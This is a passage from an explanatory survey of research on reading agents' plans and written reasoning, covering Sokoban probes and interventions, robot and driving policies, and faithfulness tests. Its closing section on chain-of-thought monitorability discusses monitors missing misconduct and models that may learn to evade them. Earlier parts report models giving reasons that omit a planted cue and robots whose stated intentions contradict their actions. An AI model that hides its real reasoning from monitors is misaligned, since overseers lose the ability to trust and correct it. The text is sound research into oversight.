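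Other tests also suggest that answers and actions are only loosely connected. When Zakershahrak replaced the specialised parts with a less specialised design, reachability overlap fell by 0.18 but return by only 0.04. The answers are side readouts, and they do not come from exactly the same activations as the action, because the question affects how the network processes the state. The correct answers used in training came from the rules of the grid world, so the network learned what the agent could reach, which may differ from where it intends to go.

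The network can also leave a question unanswered when its confidence is low. When it answered only 80% of questions, its accuracy was 95%. This makes it a more reliable source of facts about the grid, but high confidence does not show that a fact influenced the agent's move.

### From a prediction to a reason

These designs differ in whether editing a prediction can change the agent's action. In the driving example, raising B's crash term from −6 to −3 would bring B's total to 4 and make the agent choose B. Editing a predicted feature in Lin and colleagues' agents can change the action in the same way. Editing a belief map or a QDIN answer about reachability does not change the action, however accurate the prediction was.

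Even when an agent uses its predictions to choose an action, not every outcome it expects is a reason for that choice. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) proposes that an agent intended an outcome if guaranteeing the same outcome under an alternative action would make the alternative at least as good. If the driving agent's option B had the same crash risk as A, B's total would rise to 8 − 1 − 1 = 6, which beats A's 3, so the agent chose A for its lower crash risk. If B instead had only A's fuel use, its total would be 8 − 6 − 2 = 0, so the agent did not choose A in order to burn more fuel, although it expected to. A belief map alone cannot make this distinction because it shows intended states and side effects in the same way.

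People may also want to know what led to the prediction. Suppose two agents both have a crash term of −6 for action B. One detects ice, while the other relies on a roadside sign that stood near icy bends during training. Their bars and minimal sufficient explanations are identical, but on an icy road without the sign, only the first agent would still predict the danger. Anderson and colleagues computed a saliency map for each bar, which might point to the ice or the sign. Such a map explains the prediction but not necessarily the action, a distinction that *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025) makes explicit. If ice lowers the crash term by 3 for both A and B, it strongly affects both predictions but doesn't change the choice.

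An agent can also predict a crash without working through the events that lead to it. During training, each update carries information about later rewards back to earlier states, so the trained network can output −6 in a single pass without representing the skid, the barrier or any other step in between. Some agents may still compute such steps before they act, but the reward bars look the same either way, so researchers have to search the hidden activations for a plan.

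## Reading plans from hidden states

Reward bars and belief maps show predictions from outputs that designers added. An ordinary agent has no output for a plan, so any plan it forms exists only in its activations. Two groups have found such plans in an agent that plays the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, and one also worked out much of how the network builds them.

### An agent whose memory has the shape of the board

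In Sokoban, the player pushes four boxes onto four targets on a board with walls. The player can push a box but not pull it, so one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The agent earns 1 point for each box it pushes onto a target and 10 for finishing, and loses 0.01 at every step. Planning the pushes in advance therefore helps the agent score higher.

Some agents are designed to plan. MuZero, for instance, learns a model of its game and uses a search algorithm to try out moves in that model. The Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), which Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019, has no separate model of the game and no built-in search, yet it plays Sokoban better than MuZero. It also solves more puzzles if it has to wait a few steps before its first move. Planning would explain these results, but so might many good rules of thumb.

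The DRC agent that Bush and colleagues studied has three recurrent layers. Each layer's memory is an 8-by-8 grid, the same size as the board, with 32 numbers for each square. At every step of the game, the network runs through its three layers three times, and each run is called a tick. The layers are convolutional, meaning they apply the same weights to every square and its neighbours. The network can therefore store information about a square of the board in the matching square of the grid, so researchers know where to look for it first.

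### Two concepts for each square

Bush and colleagues count an agent as planning if it forms possible sequences of future actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is influenced by them when it acts. They began by guessing how such a plan might be stored. What happens to a square in Sokoban depends on the squares next to it, so they guessed that the agent plans square by square, with two concepts:

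- agent approach direction, the direction in which the agent will move when it next steps onto the square
- box push direction, the direction in which the agent will next push a box off the square

Each concept has five possible values: up, down, left, right and never. If the agent will push a box right from square 1 through square 2 to a target on square 3, squares 1 and 2 both have the push direction "right". The correct values depend on what the agent does later, so the researchers had to record whole episodes before they could label any board.

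The smallest linear probe takes only the 32 numbers g for one square. If w_k is its list of weights for value k, the score for that value is:

score_k = w_k · g

The same 160 parameters, in five lists of 32 weights, apply to every square. The researchers trained the probes on about 107,000 steps from 3,000 episodes and tested them on about 26,000 steps from 1,000 other episodes.

Accuracy would be a poor measure here, because the agent never pushes a box off most squares. A probe that always answered "never" would be right about nine times in ten. Bush and colleagues therefore used the macro F1 score. For each value, F1 combines the share of the probe's answers that are correct with the share of true cases that it finds, and the macro score averages the five results equally. The probe that always answers "never" would score about 0.19. Averaging the published results for the five values gives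 these scores for the second layer and for baseline probes on the raw board:

| What the probe receives | Agent approach | Box push |
|---|---|---|
| Raw board, one square | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| Hidden state, one square | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Raw board, 3-by-3 squares | 0.46 | 0.52 |
| Hidden state, 3-by-3 squares | 0.89 | 0.95 |

The single-square baseline is easy to beat because its only input is whether that square holds a wall, a box, a target or the agent. With nine squares as input, the baseline's scores double, while the hidden-state probes gain very little. The researchers found the same pattern with patches of 25 and 49 squares. This suggests that the network stores what it has computed about a square at that square, rather than spreading it over the neighbours.

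The baselines are all linear, so none of them could search for a route. A large network trained on the whole board might well predict the agent's pushes. The comparison shows that the DRC network has already done most of the computation needed to predict them.

### Plans that change from tick to tick

The probe's outputs for every square can be drawn as arrows on the board. The arrows usually form connected routes from particular boxes to particular targets. Mistakes are common, though, and more common in the agent's own path than in the box routes. Bush and colleagues suspect that the network mainly plans the box routes and fills in the agent's movements where needed.

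Maps from successive ticks show the routes growing. Some extend forward from a box and others backward from a target, and several grow at once. In one puzzle, the first route took a box down a corridor to the nearest target. This would have failed because the box would have blocked the agent from reaching the square it had to push from next. Over the following ticks, the arrows changed to a longer route that worked.

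The researchers also altered the puzzles. Routes still formed when the agent was missing from the board, although in some cases they later vanished. When a new wall blocked a planned route, the arrows moved to another one. When removing a wall opened a shortcut, the plan changed in three of the five published examples and stayed the same in two. These are selected cases, many from puzzles built for the purpose, and they don't show how often the agent replans successfully.

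In a larger test of 1,000 episodes, Bush and colleagues made the agent stand still for five steps, which gave it 15 extra ticks, and applied the probes after each one. The macro F1 score rose over these ticks. They treat the score as a measure of the plan's quality, but the correct labels come from what the agent went on to do, so the score would also rise if the plan became more settled without getting better.

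Another experiment supports their interpretation better. It used puzzles in which the obvious first push puts a box on a target but seals off a corridor with another box at its far end. The agent solved at least half of the 80 puzzles without waiting when the corridor was two squares long, but needed three steps of waiting to reach half when it was 14 squares long. This would be expected if a route has to grow back from the far end of the corridor before it can affect the first push. In examples with the longest corridor, the decoded path did grow backward, and the planned first push changed once the path reached the entrance.

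### Writing a different plan into the network

A readable plan might still play no part in the agent's moves, so Bush and colleagues tried to change it. To make the network represent value k at a square, they added the probe's own weights for that value to the activations there:

g′ = g + w_k

The probe's score for k then rises by the sum of the squared weights, because w_k · (g + w_k) = w_k · g + w_k · w_k. For example, suppose each square has two numbers, g = (1.5, 0), and the probe's weights are (1, 0) for "never" and (0, 2) for "left". The scores are 1.5 for "never" and 0 for "left". Adding the weights for "left" gives g′ = (1.5, 2), which raises the score for "left" to 4. The probe now reads "left", but only the agent's behaviour can show whether the rest of the network uses the new numbers as a plan to go left.

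The researchers built puzzles with a short route and a long route to the same goal. In one set the agent chose its own route, and in the other it chose the route of a box. Each set had 25 designs, which they rotated and reflected to make 200 puzzles. Without intervention, the agent chose the short route. The researchers added the weights for "never" to the squares of the short route at every step. They also added a direction to one square to start the agent or the box on the long route, and stopped adding it once the agent or the box had set off. An intervention counted as a success only if the agent solved the puzzle by the long route. As a control, they repeated everything with random weights of similar size.

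| Success rate | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's path, trained probes | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent's path, random weights | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box route, trained probes | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box route, random weights | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

Trained probes did far better than random weights in every layer, with the smallest gap for box routes in layer 1. Random weights still diverted the agent's path in about 30% of cases, but the results varied widely between the five random sets, with a standard deviation of 33 to 38 percentage points. Some of these sets must have been quite effective at keeping the agent off the short path.

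The part of the intervention that marked the short route as "never" mattered a great deal for the agent's path and less for box routes. Bush and colleagues infer that the agent plans its own path largely by avoiding certain squares. The intervention hardly changed the plan when they multiplied the added weights by a small number, and it succeeded less often at large values than at moderate ones, probably because the activations no longer resembled any that the network had produced in training.

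In the published examples, the interventions also changed the probe's readings for squares that the researchers had not edited. The researchers wrote a direction into only the first square of the long route, but four steps into the game, the probe decoded the complete route. The network had apparently extended the new plan by itself.

The same method could also improve the agent's play. The agent solved none of 200 further corridor puzzles unless it could wait first. Writing a suitable direction into the hidden state at the corridor's entrance made it solve puzzles without waiting. The effect varied by layer. In layer 2, writing in the agent's step into the corridor worked very well, but writing in the box's push did no better than random weights.

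### When the plans appear in training

The agent trained for 250 million game steps. For the first 50 million, Bush and colleagues saved a copy every million steps and trained new probes for each copy, since the labels depend on how that copy plays. The probes' scores improved mostly early in training, although probes for the fully trained agent still scored somewhat higher than those for the 50-million-step copy.

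For each copy, they also counted how many of 1,000 medium-difficulty puzzles it could solve only when given five steps to wait. Copies benefited reliably from waiting only once the probes could read the two concepts well. This fits the idea that the agent uses the extra time to plan. On its own it would be weak evidence, because many abilities improve together early in training. The interventions provide stronger evidence.

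### From probes to channels

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) found that the plan can be read without a probe. They examined another DRC agent with three layers and three ticks, trained on 10-by-10 boards. Each layer has 32 channels the size of the board, and the researchers inspected all 96 by hand.

| Type of channel | Number |
|---|---|
| Future pushes of a box in one direction | 20 |
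| Future moves of the agent in one direction | 10 |
| Mixtures of several directions | 29 |
| The next action | 8 |
| Positions of targets, boxes or the agent | 8 |
| No label found | 21 |

The first three types make up the 59 path channels. A high value at a square in a "box right" channel means a box on that square will move right.

Some of these channels are short-term, covering roughly the next 10 steps, and others are long-term, covering later steps. The long-term channels matter when two boxes have to cross the same square in different directions. The long-term channel stores the second push until the first is over, and the value then passes to the short-term channel. Bush and colleagues' concept covers only the next push off each square, so their maps could not show the second push.

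To test the labels, Taufeeque and colleagues erased what a group of channels had stored from earlier steps and let the network recompute them from the current board. Doing this to the path channels lowered the share of puzzles the agent solved by 57.6%. The drop was 10.5% for the other 37 channels and 41.3% for 37 randomly chosen path channels, so the number of channels erased does not fully explain the difference.

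Taufeeque and colleagues also edited channels to make the agent take a chosen different action at each of 10,000 moments of play. Editing the box channels worked in 86.3% of cases, and using probe weights for box movement worked in 82.5%. For the agent's own movement, the figures were 53.2% and 20.7%. The 53.2% is low partly because the agent channels affect the action only when the agent isn't pushing a box, and the test included moments when it was. They conclude that probes find a predictive representation and not a causal one, because a probe also gives weight to channels that merely correlate with the plan. This fits the results for the agent's movement. For box movement, however, the probes did nearly as well as the channels, and Bush and colleagues' interventions had already changed whole routes, so it goes too far to say that the probes missed the causal representation entirely.

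### How a route grows and how it is pruned

Since each path channel has a plain meaning, the kernels, small grids of weights that connect one channel to another, can be read as rules. The first kernels respond to the picture of the board and start short pieces of route next to boxes, targets and the agent. Others, which Taufeeque and colleagues call plan extension kernels, lengthen these pieces. One kind extends a route in the direction of travel, another backward, and a third lets it turn a corner. The weights for going straight are larger than those for turning, so routes tend to turn only where they can't continue straight.

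The table illustrates the process with a simplified row of squares, where a box on square 1 has to go right to a target on square 6. It gives the sign of the "box right" channel at each square. In the second case, there is a wall on square 4.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open row, start | + | | | | + |
| Open row, later | + | + | | + | + |
| Open row, end | + | + | + | + | + |
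| Blocked row, start | + | + | + | − | |
| Blocked row, later | + | + | − | − | |
| Blocked row, end | + | − | − | − | |

In the open row, the piece from the box and the piece from the target meet in the middle. In the blocked row, the wall produces a negative value, and the kernel that extends routes backward carries this value back towards the box. The route disappears starting at its far end, which leaves room for another route. Negative values at targets also stop routes from running past the targets.

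If two routes from the same box both work, the short-term channels for the two directions suppress each other until only the stronger remains active. When Taufeeque and colleagues set the weights connecting these channels to zero in a puzzle with two equally good routes, both channels stayed active. They also multiplied the extension kernels by 1.4, which kept longer routes stable, and the agent solved a puzzle on a 40-by-40 board. A probe could have detected the plan, but it would not have identified which weights to change. They found extension kernels and mutual suppression in four other agents trained from different random starting points.

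The account explains why the agent tends to choose short routes even though the path channels do not represent a route's length. Routes grow by a few squares per tick, so a shorter one usually connects first and then suppresses its rivals. Taufeeque and colleagues exploited this to make the agent take the longer of two routes. Mutual suppression might also explain why Bush and colleagues' agent sometimes ignored a new shortcut, because a finished route would suppress any new one, but neither group tested this.

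Whether this counts as evaluating plans depends on the definition of "evaluating". The network rejects routes that run into walls, which fits Bush and colleagues' definition, but it doesn't appear to calculate the reward for each route and compare them. Taufeeque and colleagues go further and call the agent a mesa-optimizer, a term that Hubinger and colleagues introduced in 2019 for a trained system that itself pursues goals through internal reasoning. They base this on the planning process and on a similarity between the path channels and a value function, though they acknowledge that the similarity is incomplete because the channels don't account for the penalty for each step.

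Taufeeque and colleagues describe their work as partial reverse-engineering. They could not label 21 channels, and the 10.5% drop shows that the channels outside the plan matter too. Many kernels match the ideal pattern only after a shift or with an extra square or two, and the clearest pictures are averages over many kernels. It is still a conjecture that the network estimates its future reward by counting the active squares in the path channels.

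### Other networks and games

Bush and colleagues also report evidence of planning in DRC agents with one tick per step and with nine. They found it in a Sokoban-playing ResNet, a standard image network, so the DRC's repeated ticks are not essential to planning. They also have preliminary probe results from the game Mini PacMan. All of these agents play games on a grid, and Bush and colleagues say it remains an open question whether a general-purpose agent can learn to plan in a general environment.

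The 2024 paper *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, by Jenner and colleagues, covers a game outside this family of puzzles. Bush and colleagues cite it as an exception among studies of game-playing networks, most of which test only whether a network represents certain concepts. They add that it does not investigate a wider capacity to plan. A network could represent a later move without comparing alternatives or dropping a line of play that fails, so look-ahead meets only part of their definition of planning.

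### Steering movement through single units

In *Human-AI Shared Control via Policy Dissection*, Li, Peng and colleagues (2022) studied driving agents and walking robots, whose networks have no board-shaped memory. They looked for single units, each producing one number, that govern properties of the movement such as speed or rate of turning. The method does not read plans, because these properties describe current movement, but people can use the units to give commands to a trained policy.

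The matching relies on rhythm. The researchers run the policy for five episodes and record every unit and every property over time. They convert each recording into a spectrogram, which shows how strong each frequency is at each moment, and add up the squared differences between the spectrogram of each unit and that of each property. The unit with the smallest difference is assigned to the property. They then measure p, the average shift between the two waves, to find out whether raising the unit raises or lowers the property:

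ρ = 1 − |2p| / π

If the waves rise and fall together, p is 0 and ρ is 1. If one rises whenever the other falls, p is π and ρ is −1. When a person presses a key to steer the agent, the system overwrites the unit's output with ρ times a chosen strength.

Li and colleagues trained driving agents in light traffic and tested them on 20 new maps with obstacles and three times as many cars. An agent trained with PPO, a common algorithm, reached its destination in 75% of runs on its own and in 95% with a person pressing keys. People driving the whole way also succeeded in 95% of runs. When people took over the steering and pedals in difficult moments, the rate was 92%, and they had to act in about 31 steps per run, compared with fewer than 3 when they pressed keys. A four-legged robot that could not sense obstacles moved 16.9 units forward through a field of them with a person's help and 6.6 without.

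These results show that the units affect movement in useful ways. Much of the improvement comes from the person, who can see the obstacles and decides when to swerve. Success with the keys also doesn't explain why the policy turns when it drives alone, because other units might normally cause those turns. Li and colleagues tested only continuous control with lists of measurements as input, and they give no guarantee of safety.

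### The option a language model does not choose

*Before the Choice* examines whether a language model about to choose between two routes represents only the one it will take or also the one it will reject. The rejected route never appears in the output, so behaviour can't show whether the model represents it.

Each prompt describes a small network of places with two first moves, A and B, rules for what leads where, and rewards at the ends. The model, Gemma-4-31B, answers with one letter. It was correct in all 60 trials with two-step routes and in 48 of 60 with four-step routes. The probe used the activations just before the answer to predict which of six candidates was the second place on the rejected route. A success required correct predictions on two related versions of a prompt, so random guessing would succeed in about 1 case in 36, or 2.8%.

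On 293 such pairs the probe scored 2.0%, while a baseline that used a few features of the text and the model's choice scored 19.5%. Later checks showed that the probe was at fault, since it could not identify even places that the prompt linked directly to the chosen move. Its low score therefore does not show that the model fails to represent the rejected route.

A better probe compared the activations before the answer with those the model had produced when reading each place's name. It reached 68.8% in exploratory tests. But only two places lay two steps from the start, one on each route, and a decoder that identified the place on the chosen route and then named the other one scored 81.8%. The probe could therefore have succeeded without any information about the rejected route.

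The last version used matched prompts to rule this out. The two prompts in each pair had the same chosen route and candidates and differed only in the rejected route, where the first candidate led to a reward in one prompt and the second did in the other. A decoder that uses only the choice and the candidates gives the same answer for both prompts, so it can't be right in more than half of them. The probe was right in 52.1%, not distinguishable from chance (p = 0.18). It passed its checks on the chosen route, identifying the first place in 88.6% of cases and the correct continuation in 75.6%. When the changed rules came earlier in the prompt, the probe reached 70.3% on the rejected route, but the activations for the candidates could then also differ between the two prompts.

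The model's choice could be read from its activations before it answered, with 97 to 100% accuracy depending on the layer. This is weak evidence of planning, because the researcher recorded the activations at the last token of the prompt, where the network is already computing its answer and may have determined it earlier. The researcher did not change any activations to see whether the choice would change, so the study has no counterpart to the Sokoban interventions and leaves open whether the model represents rejected routes in some other form. The study also cites Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), who found information about correct but unused continuations inside language models on several tasks.

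### Guessing the right concept

Bush and colleagues also tested whether the agent stores its plan as a list of actions, such as left, left, up, right. They trained probes to predict the action 1 to 10 steps ahead from a layer's whole memory. These probes had 10,240 parameters, 64 times as many as the small probes, but did only slightly better than a baseline on the raw board. A map of arrows doesn't contain a list of actions in any simple form, because it often leaves open which of several routes the agent will follow first. Researchers who had tried only this reasonable idea could have concluded that the agent has no plan.

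Small differences in the definition mattered less. The probes did somewhat worse at predicting how the agent would leave a square or how a box would arrive on it. Predicting only whether the agent would ever return to a square was slightly easier than predicting the direction. A linear probe's failure shows at most that the network does not store that concept in a linear form.

Taufeeque and colleagues relied less on a prior guess, because they looked at all the channels before naming them. They could do so because there were only 96, each laid out like the board. In the Gemma experiment, a single token has over 333,000 numbers with no such layout. Policy Dissection avoids inspection by hand but needs a list of properties to match. It always returns the best-matching unit, even if no unit matches well, so the researcher still has to test that unit by overwriting it.

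When a probe finds nothing, the most useful safeguard is a positive control, which tests the probe on something the network must represent. *Before the Choice* included one in its first run of the matched prompts. The probe identified the first place on the chosen route in only 39.9% of cases, well below the 80% threshold set in advance, so its failure on the rejected route counted as inconclusive. The probe passed the control with more training data and a different layer, which made its 52.1% result on the rejected route evidence about the model as well as the probe.

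## Written reasoning as a view of the agent's decisions

Researchers who look for a plan in an agent's activations first have to guess how the network stores it. Designers can avoid this by training the policy to write a few sentences in ordinary language before each action. People can then read what the agent is apparently about to do, and anyone with access to the system can edit the sentences before the agent acts. The text is an in-path readout, but the network also receives the observation when it computes the action, so the text may influence the action much less than a reader would assume.

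### Thought Cloning

In *Thought Cloning*, Hu and Clune (2023) built a policy from two networks for BabyAI, a grid world of nine rooms with doors, keys, balls and boxes. The agent gets a mission in English and sees only the 7-by-7 block of squares in front of it. At each step, the Thought Generator reads the mission, the observations so far and its own earlier thoughts, and writes a short sentence such as "open red door to explore". The Action Generator reads the mission, the observations and the new sentence, and picks an action.

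The agent learns by imitation instead of from rewards. Each demonstration pairs every action with a sentence, and training minimises the sum over all steps t of

−α ln P(thought_t | mission, observations, earlier thoughts) − ln P(action_t | mission, observations, thought_t)

The number α, which Hu and Clune set to 2, sets how much weight the loss gives to the thoughts. If the networks give the demonstrated thought a probability of 0.5 and the demonstrated action 0.9, the step adds 2 × 0.69 + 0.11 = 1.49 to the loss. In the second term, the Action Generator has the mission and the observations as well as the thought, so it could learn to ignore the thought and still predict the action.

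A hand-coded solver produced the million demonstrations. Hu and Clune used fixed rules to translate the solver's internal state into sentences, so the sentences describe the process that chose the actions. Human commentary, which they hope to use later, would not always describe how the person chose their actions. The agent trained on both sentences and actions learned faster and solved more missions than one that copied only the actions. It also outperformed an agent with nearly the same architecture but no training on the sentences.

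To test how informative the thoughts were, Hu and Clune counted how often the agent stated an action in its thoughts before taking it, excluding movement. It did so almost every time, even on missions much harder than those in training. They also stopped the agent whenever a thought mentioned a forbidden act, such as picking up a ball, which prevented nearly all violations. Both results show that the thoughts predict the actions, but the same results would occur if the two networks had separately worked out the same plan from the same observations.

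Another experiment gives better evidence that the agent uses its thoughts. When Hu and Clune replaced the agent's thoughts with the solver's, the agent succeeded on nearly all missions, including the hardest. The Action Generator was unchanged, so the improvement must have come through the text.

The thoughts also helped with debugging. An early version did well in training but got stuck in tests, where it switched back and forth between wrong ideas. Hu and Clune realised that the Action Generator had always received perfect thoughts during training, so the agent had never practised recovering from a mistake. They fixed this by gradually replacing the perfect thoughts with the agent's own.

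### Robot policies that write before they move

A vision-language-action model is a language model that takes a camera image and an instruction and outputs robot movements. *Robotic Control via Embodied Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Zawalski, Chen et al., 2024) trains one such model, OpenVLA, to write six things before each action: the task in its own words, a plan, the current subtask, the next movement (such as "move left"), the gripper's position in the image, and the positions of the objects. This raises the output per action from 7 tokens to about 350. The same network writes the reasoning and the action, and it can still use the image and the instruction directly when it writes the action.

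The training examples came from recordings of robots at work, which contained no reasoning, so Zawalski and colleagues added it afterwards. They derived the "next movement" from where the robot actually went over the following four time steps, and had Google's Gemini write a plan and brief justifications to fit. The policy therefore learned from explanations that Gemini wrote for movements it had already been given.

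In 314 trials per policy on a real robot arm, the reasoning policy succeeded 66% of the time from a familiar camera angle and 64% from an unfamiliar one. The same model without reasoning succeeded 44% and 30% of the time. The text also helped explain failures. When the robot reached for a hammer instead of a screwdriver, its reasoning had labelled the hammer as a screwdriver. Zawalski and colleagues caution that the policy could write one plan and carry out another, though they found text and action usually agreed.

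In another test, on the hardest tasks, a person could correct the robot's reasoning by interrupting once per attempt with a comment, such as where the screwdriver was. ChatGPT rewrote the reasoning to include the correction, and the robot acted on the new version for five steps. This raised the success rate from 32% to 80%. The text can therefore steer this robot, but the corrections also contained information that the policy had missed, so the result does not show how much the robot normally relies on its own text.

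Better performance doesn't show that a policy's written reasoning reflects how it chose its action. In *Training Strategies for Efficient Embodied Reasoning*, Chen, Belkhale and colleagues (2025) trained some policies with reasoning but had them act without writing any. On the simulated tasks of LIBERO-90, these policies succeeded about 90% of the time, as did policies that wrote out their reasoning. On real robot tasks, the policies that wrote out their reasoning still performed best. At least part of the benefit can therefore come from learning to reason during training, even if the policy writes no reasoning when it acts. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) distinguish functional reasoning, which improves performance, from faithful reasoning, which reflects how the policy chose its action.

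### How reinforcement learning can bypass the text

Language-model agents that use tools or write code work in much the same way. The agent writes a chain of thought and then an action, such as a command. If developers train it by rewarding successful outcomes, a success makes every token in that run more likely, including reasoning that contributed nothing. Such training does not directly reward the agent for making its action depend on its written reasoning.

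Foutter and colleagues describe the problem formally. A policy that observes o, writes reasoning z and takes action a has the joint probability

P(z, a | o) = P(z | o) × P(a | z, o)

The bypass is the o in the last factor. In their driving policies, z consists of a description of the scene, a justification, and a decision such as "keep lane". A perfectly faithful policy would compute its path from the decision alone. If someone changed "keep lane" to "turn right", the car would turn right, whatever the camera image showed. A useful driving policy probably couldn't meet this standard, because the words "turn right" don't describe the shape of the road.

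Foutter and colleagues compared the driving model Alpamayo before and after reinforcement learning. An annotator judged both versions' reasoning on 200 scenes. Steering improved most reliably where the reasoning also improved, but driving often improved where the reasoning stayed the same or got worse.

### Testing faithfulness by cutting the text short

An experimenter can stop the reasoning early and force the agent to act. If the action matches the one the agent takes after reasoning in full, the remaining text probably had little effect on it. *Fast ECoT* (2025) applies this test to robots by forcing an action after each reasoning step and measuring its distance from the final action. The distance was notably small when the policy had to act before writing any reasoning, probably because the underlying model, OpenVLA, had originally learned to act without reasoning.

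*VERS* includes similar tests on a small language model, Qwen3-1.7B, which often stops to check its work on maths problems. For 42.6% of the paragraphs that expressed doubt, the model would have given the right answer if forced to answer beforehand, and in 97% of these cases the check did not change that answer. Much of the checking therefore looks unnecessary, but text written after the answer appears settled can still matter. In another test, the experimenter asked for an answer at every paragraph break and ended the reasoning once four answers in a row agreed, which lowered accuracy by 13.7 points compared with letting the model continue.

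Experimenters can also plant a cue that affects the answer and check whether the reasoning mentions it. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) gave models multiple-choice examples in which the right answer was always (A). The models then chose (A) more often on new questions, but gave other reasons for the choice. This kind of test can prove that the reasoning leaves out a cause, but it can't show that the reasoning is complete, because the experimenter knows only about the planted cue.

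### Replacing the text

*Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (Trinh, Azam and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a robot follows its instruction or its own reasoning when the two disagree. The experiment used DeepThinkVLA, which writes new reasoning before every group of ten movements. The ten simulated tasks shared the same scene, so the robot could identify its task only from language. The researchers swapped object names, for example changing "turn on the stove" to "turn on the cream cheese box", and ran 600 episodes per condition.

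| Instruction | Reasoning given to the policy | Success on the original task |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Its own | 97.3% |
| Correct | Its own, with objects swapped | 76.5% |
| Objects swapped | Its own, based on the wrong instruction | 11.5% |
| Objects swapped | What it writes for the correct instruction | 59.3% |

In the last condition, the reasoning was the only input that named the right task. It raised success by 47.8 points, with gains on all ten tasks, so the text clearly affected what the robot did. Trinh and colleagues had predicted that correct reasoning would bring success to within 5 to 15 points of normal, but it stayed 38 points below. The wrong instruction may have influenced the action without going through the text, but the contradiction between the two inputs or how the researchers inserted the reasoning could also explain some of the gap.

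In *When Reasoning Helps Action*, Karnik, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that the same model depended much less on its reasoning. They changed only the reasoning, left the instruction correct, and tested the model on 100 episodes of a harder benchmark.

| Reasoning | Success |
|---|---|
| The policy's own | 86% |
| Corrected to match the scene | 89% |
| Object names changed | 87% |
| Actions reversed ("grasp" to "release") | 91% |
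| Gibberish | 90% |
| None | 91% |

None of the differences was statistically significant. The edits changed the gripper commands in 19 to 27% of cases, but not in the direction the new text implied.

Karnik and colleagues also compared the policy's stated intentions to grasp or release with what the gripper did over the next ten steps. The gripper moved as stated in 9.0% of cases, moved the opposite way in 14.9%, and barely moved in the rest. Some of the cases with little movement may be harmless, because an arm still approaching an object does not need to close its gripper yet. The opposite movements are harder to justify. When the stated intention was to release, the gripper closed almost three times as often as it opened. *Do What You Say* (2025) calls such a mismatch between a written plan and the outcome of the robot's movements the embodied chain-of-thought faithfulness gap.

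Much of the disagreement between the two studies may come from their choice of tasks. Trinh and colleagues had earlier swapped objects in the reasoning on three other sets of tasks, where the scene reveals more of the goal, and success fell by only 3.2 to 6.2 points. Karnik and colleagues estimate that their test could have missed an effect of up to about 10 points. They also cite Trinh and colleagues' finding that the policy responds to object names in its reasoning but hardly at all to spatial terms, the order of steps or whether the text makes sense. A wrong object name can therefore misdirect the robot when nothing else determines the goal, but most of what a person would read as an explanation has little influence.

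Another policy, the robot policy GraspVLA, mostly acted on written reasoning when it conflicted with the instruction. In a test cited by Trinh and colleagues, GraspVLA was given reasoning for one task and an instruction for another. It completed the task in the reasoning 94.2% of the time and never completed the one in the instruction.

### Correcting the text of a driving policy

Written reasoning also affects the driving of Alpamayo 1.5, a later version of the model. In one scene, the car approached a yellow left-turn arrow, but the model's reasoning referred to the green light for traffic going straight. When Karnik and colleagues substituted reasoning that identified the arrow and called for a stop, the planned path changed and the car slowed down.

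A second model then automated such corrections. It reads the camera images and the unfinished reasoning, and estimates the probability that the finished text will be correct. If the estimate is too low, it scores the policy's ten most likely next tokens and shifts the choice towards those that make a correct text more likely. The policy's weights do not change. Another language model rated 90.0% of the texts correct, up from 75.9%. On 300 difficult simulated drives, the collision rate fell from 15.3% to 10.7%. Over all 888 drives, it fell from 16.2% to 15.3%, which was not statistically significant.

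The same method improved DeepThinkVLA's text. The share of correct claims about whether the robot was holding something rose from 69.3% to 90.2%, but the robot's success rate went from 78.9% to 78.3%. An operator who saw only the text would have thought the robot had improved.

Foutter and colleagues tried to strengthen the link between a driving policy's written reasoning and its actions. They trained a critic, Pinocchio, to check five connections, including whether the scene description fits the image and whether the path fits the justification. They then rewarded the policy for passing these checks as well as for accurate driving. On scenes from Germany, all five connections held in 61.4% of cases, compared with 43.4% for a policy rewarded only for accurate driving. However, the average path error was about 4% higher. Gemini judged these results and had also labeled the critic's training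 data, so some of the gain may reflect Gemini's labeling criteria.

Foutter and colleagues also edited hazards, such as fires and falling cyclists, into 66 scenes. The policy trained with Pinocchio recognised the hazard in its text and responded to it in its path in 7.6% of scenes, compared with 4.6% for Alpamayo 1.5, a difference of about two scenes. They acknowledge that passing every check would not prove faithfulness, because a policy can write a consistent account and still compute its path in some other way.

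### Faithfulness and monitorability

A monitor may not need the text to be faithful. If an agent settles on an action internally and then accurately announces it in the text, the text played no part in the decision, but a monitor can still stop the agent in time. Monitorability is how well a given monitor can detect a given property from the text, and it can be high when faithfulness is low. The reverse is also possible, since an agent might reason in a code that fully determines its action but that no monitor can read.

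In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argue that developers should try to preserve readable reasoning, mainly because some of the work on hard tasks must appear in the text. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it can carry out only a limited number of successive steps in one forward pass. If a task needs more steps, the model has to write down intermediate results and read them back, because its written tokens are the only route from the last layer back to the first.

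Experiments partly support this. Trinh and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Emmons, Jenner and colleagues on text tasks that models could not solve without reasoning. When the researchers inserted a wrong intermediate step into the text, the final answer changed to match. In *VERS*, an intervention that shortened a model's reasoning did not change accuracy on the easiest problems of a maths test but lowered it by 8.2 points on the hardest. This fits the idea that hard problems need the text, although the intervention may also have done harm in other ways.

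The argument does not cover actions that the model can choose in a single pass. These may well include a robot's next small movement and a simple but harmful command. Models may also learn to evade monitors. Such failures can be hard to see in average results. Suppose a monitor sees both actions and reasoning in 100 cases of misconduct. The actions reveal the misconduct in 90 cases, and only the reasoning could reveal it in the other 10. If the monitor catches all 90 but only 5 of the 10, its detection rate is 95%, yet it misses half of the cases that depend on reading the text. According to Trinh and colleagues, Shiromani and Richter (2026) found that monitors do far worse on these cases.

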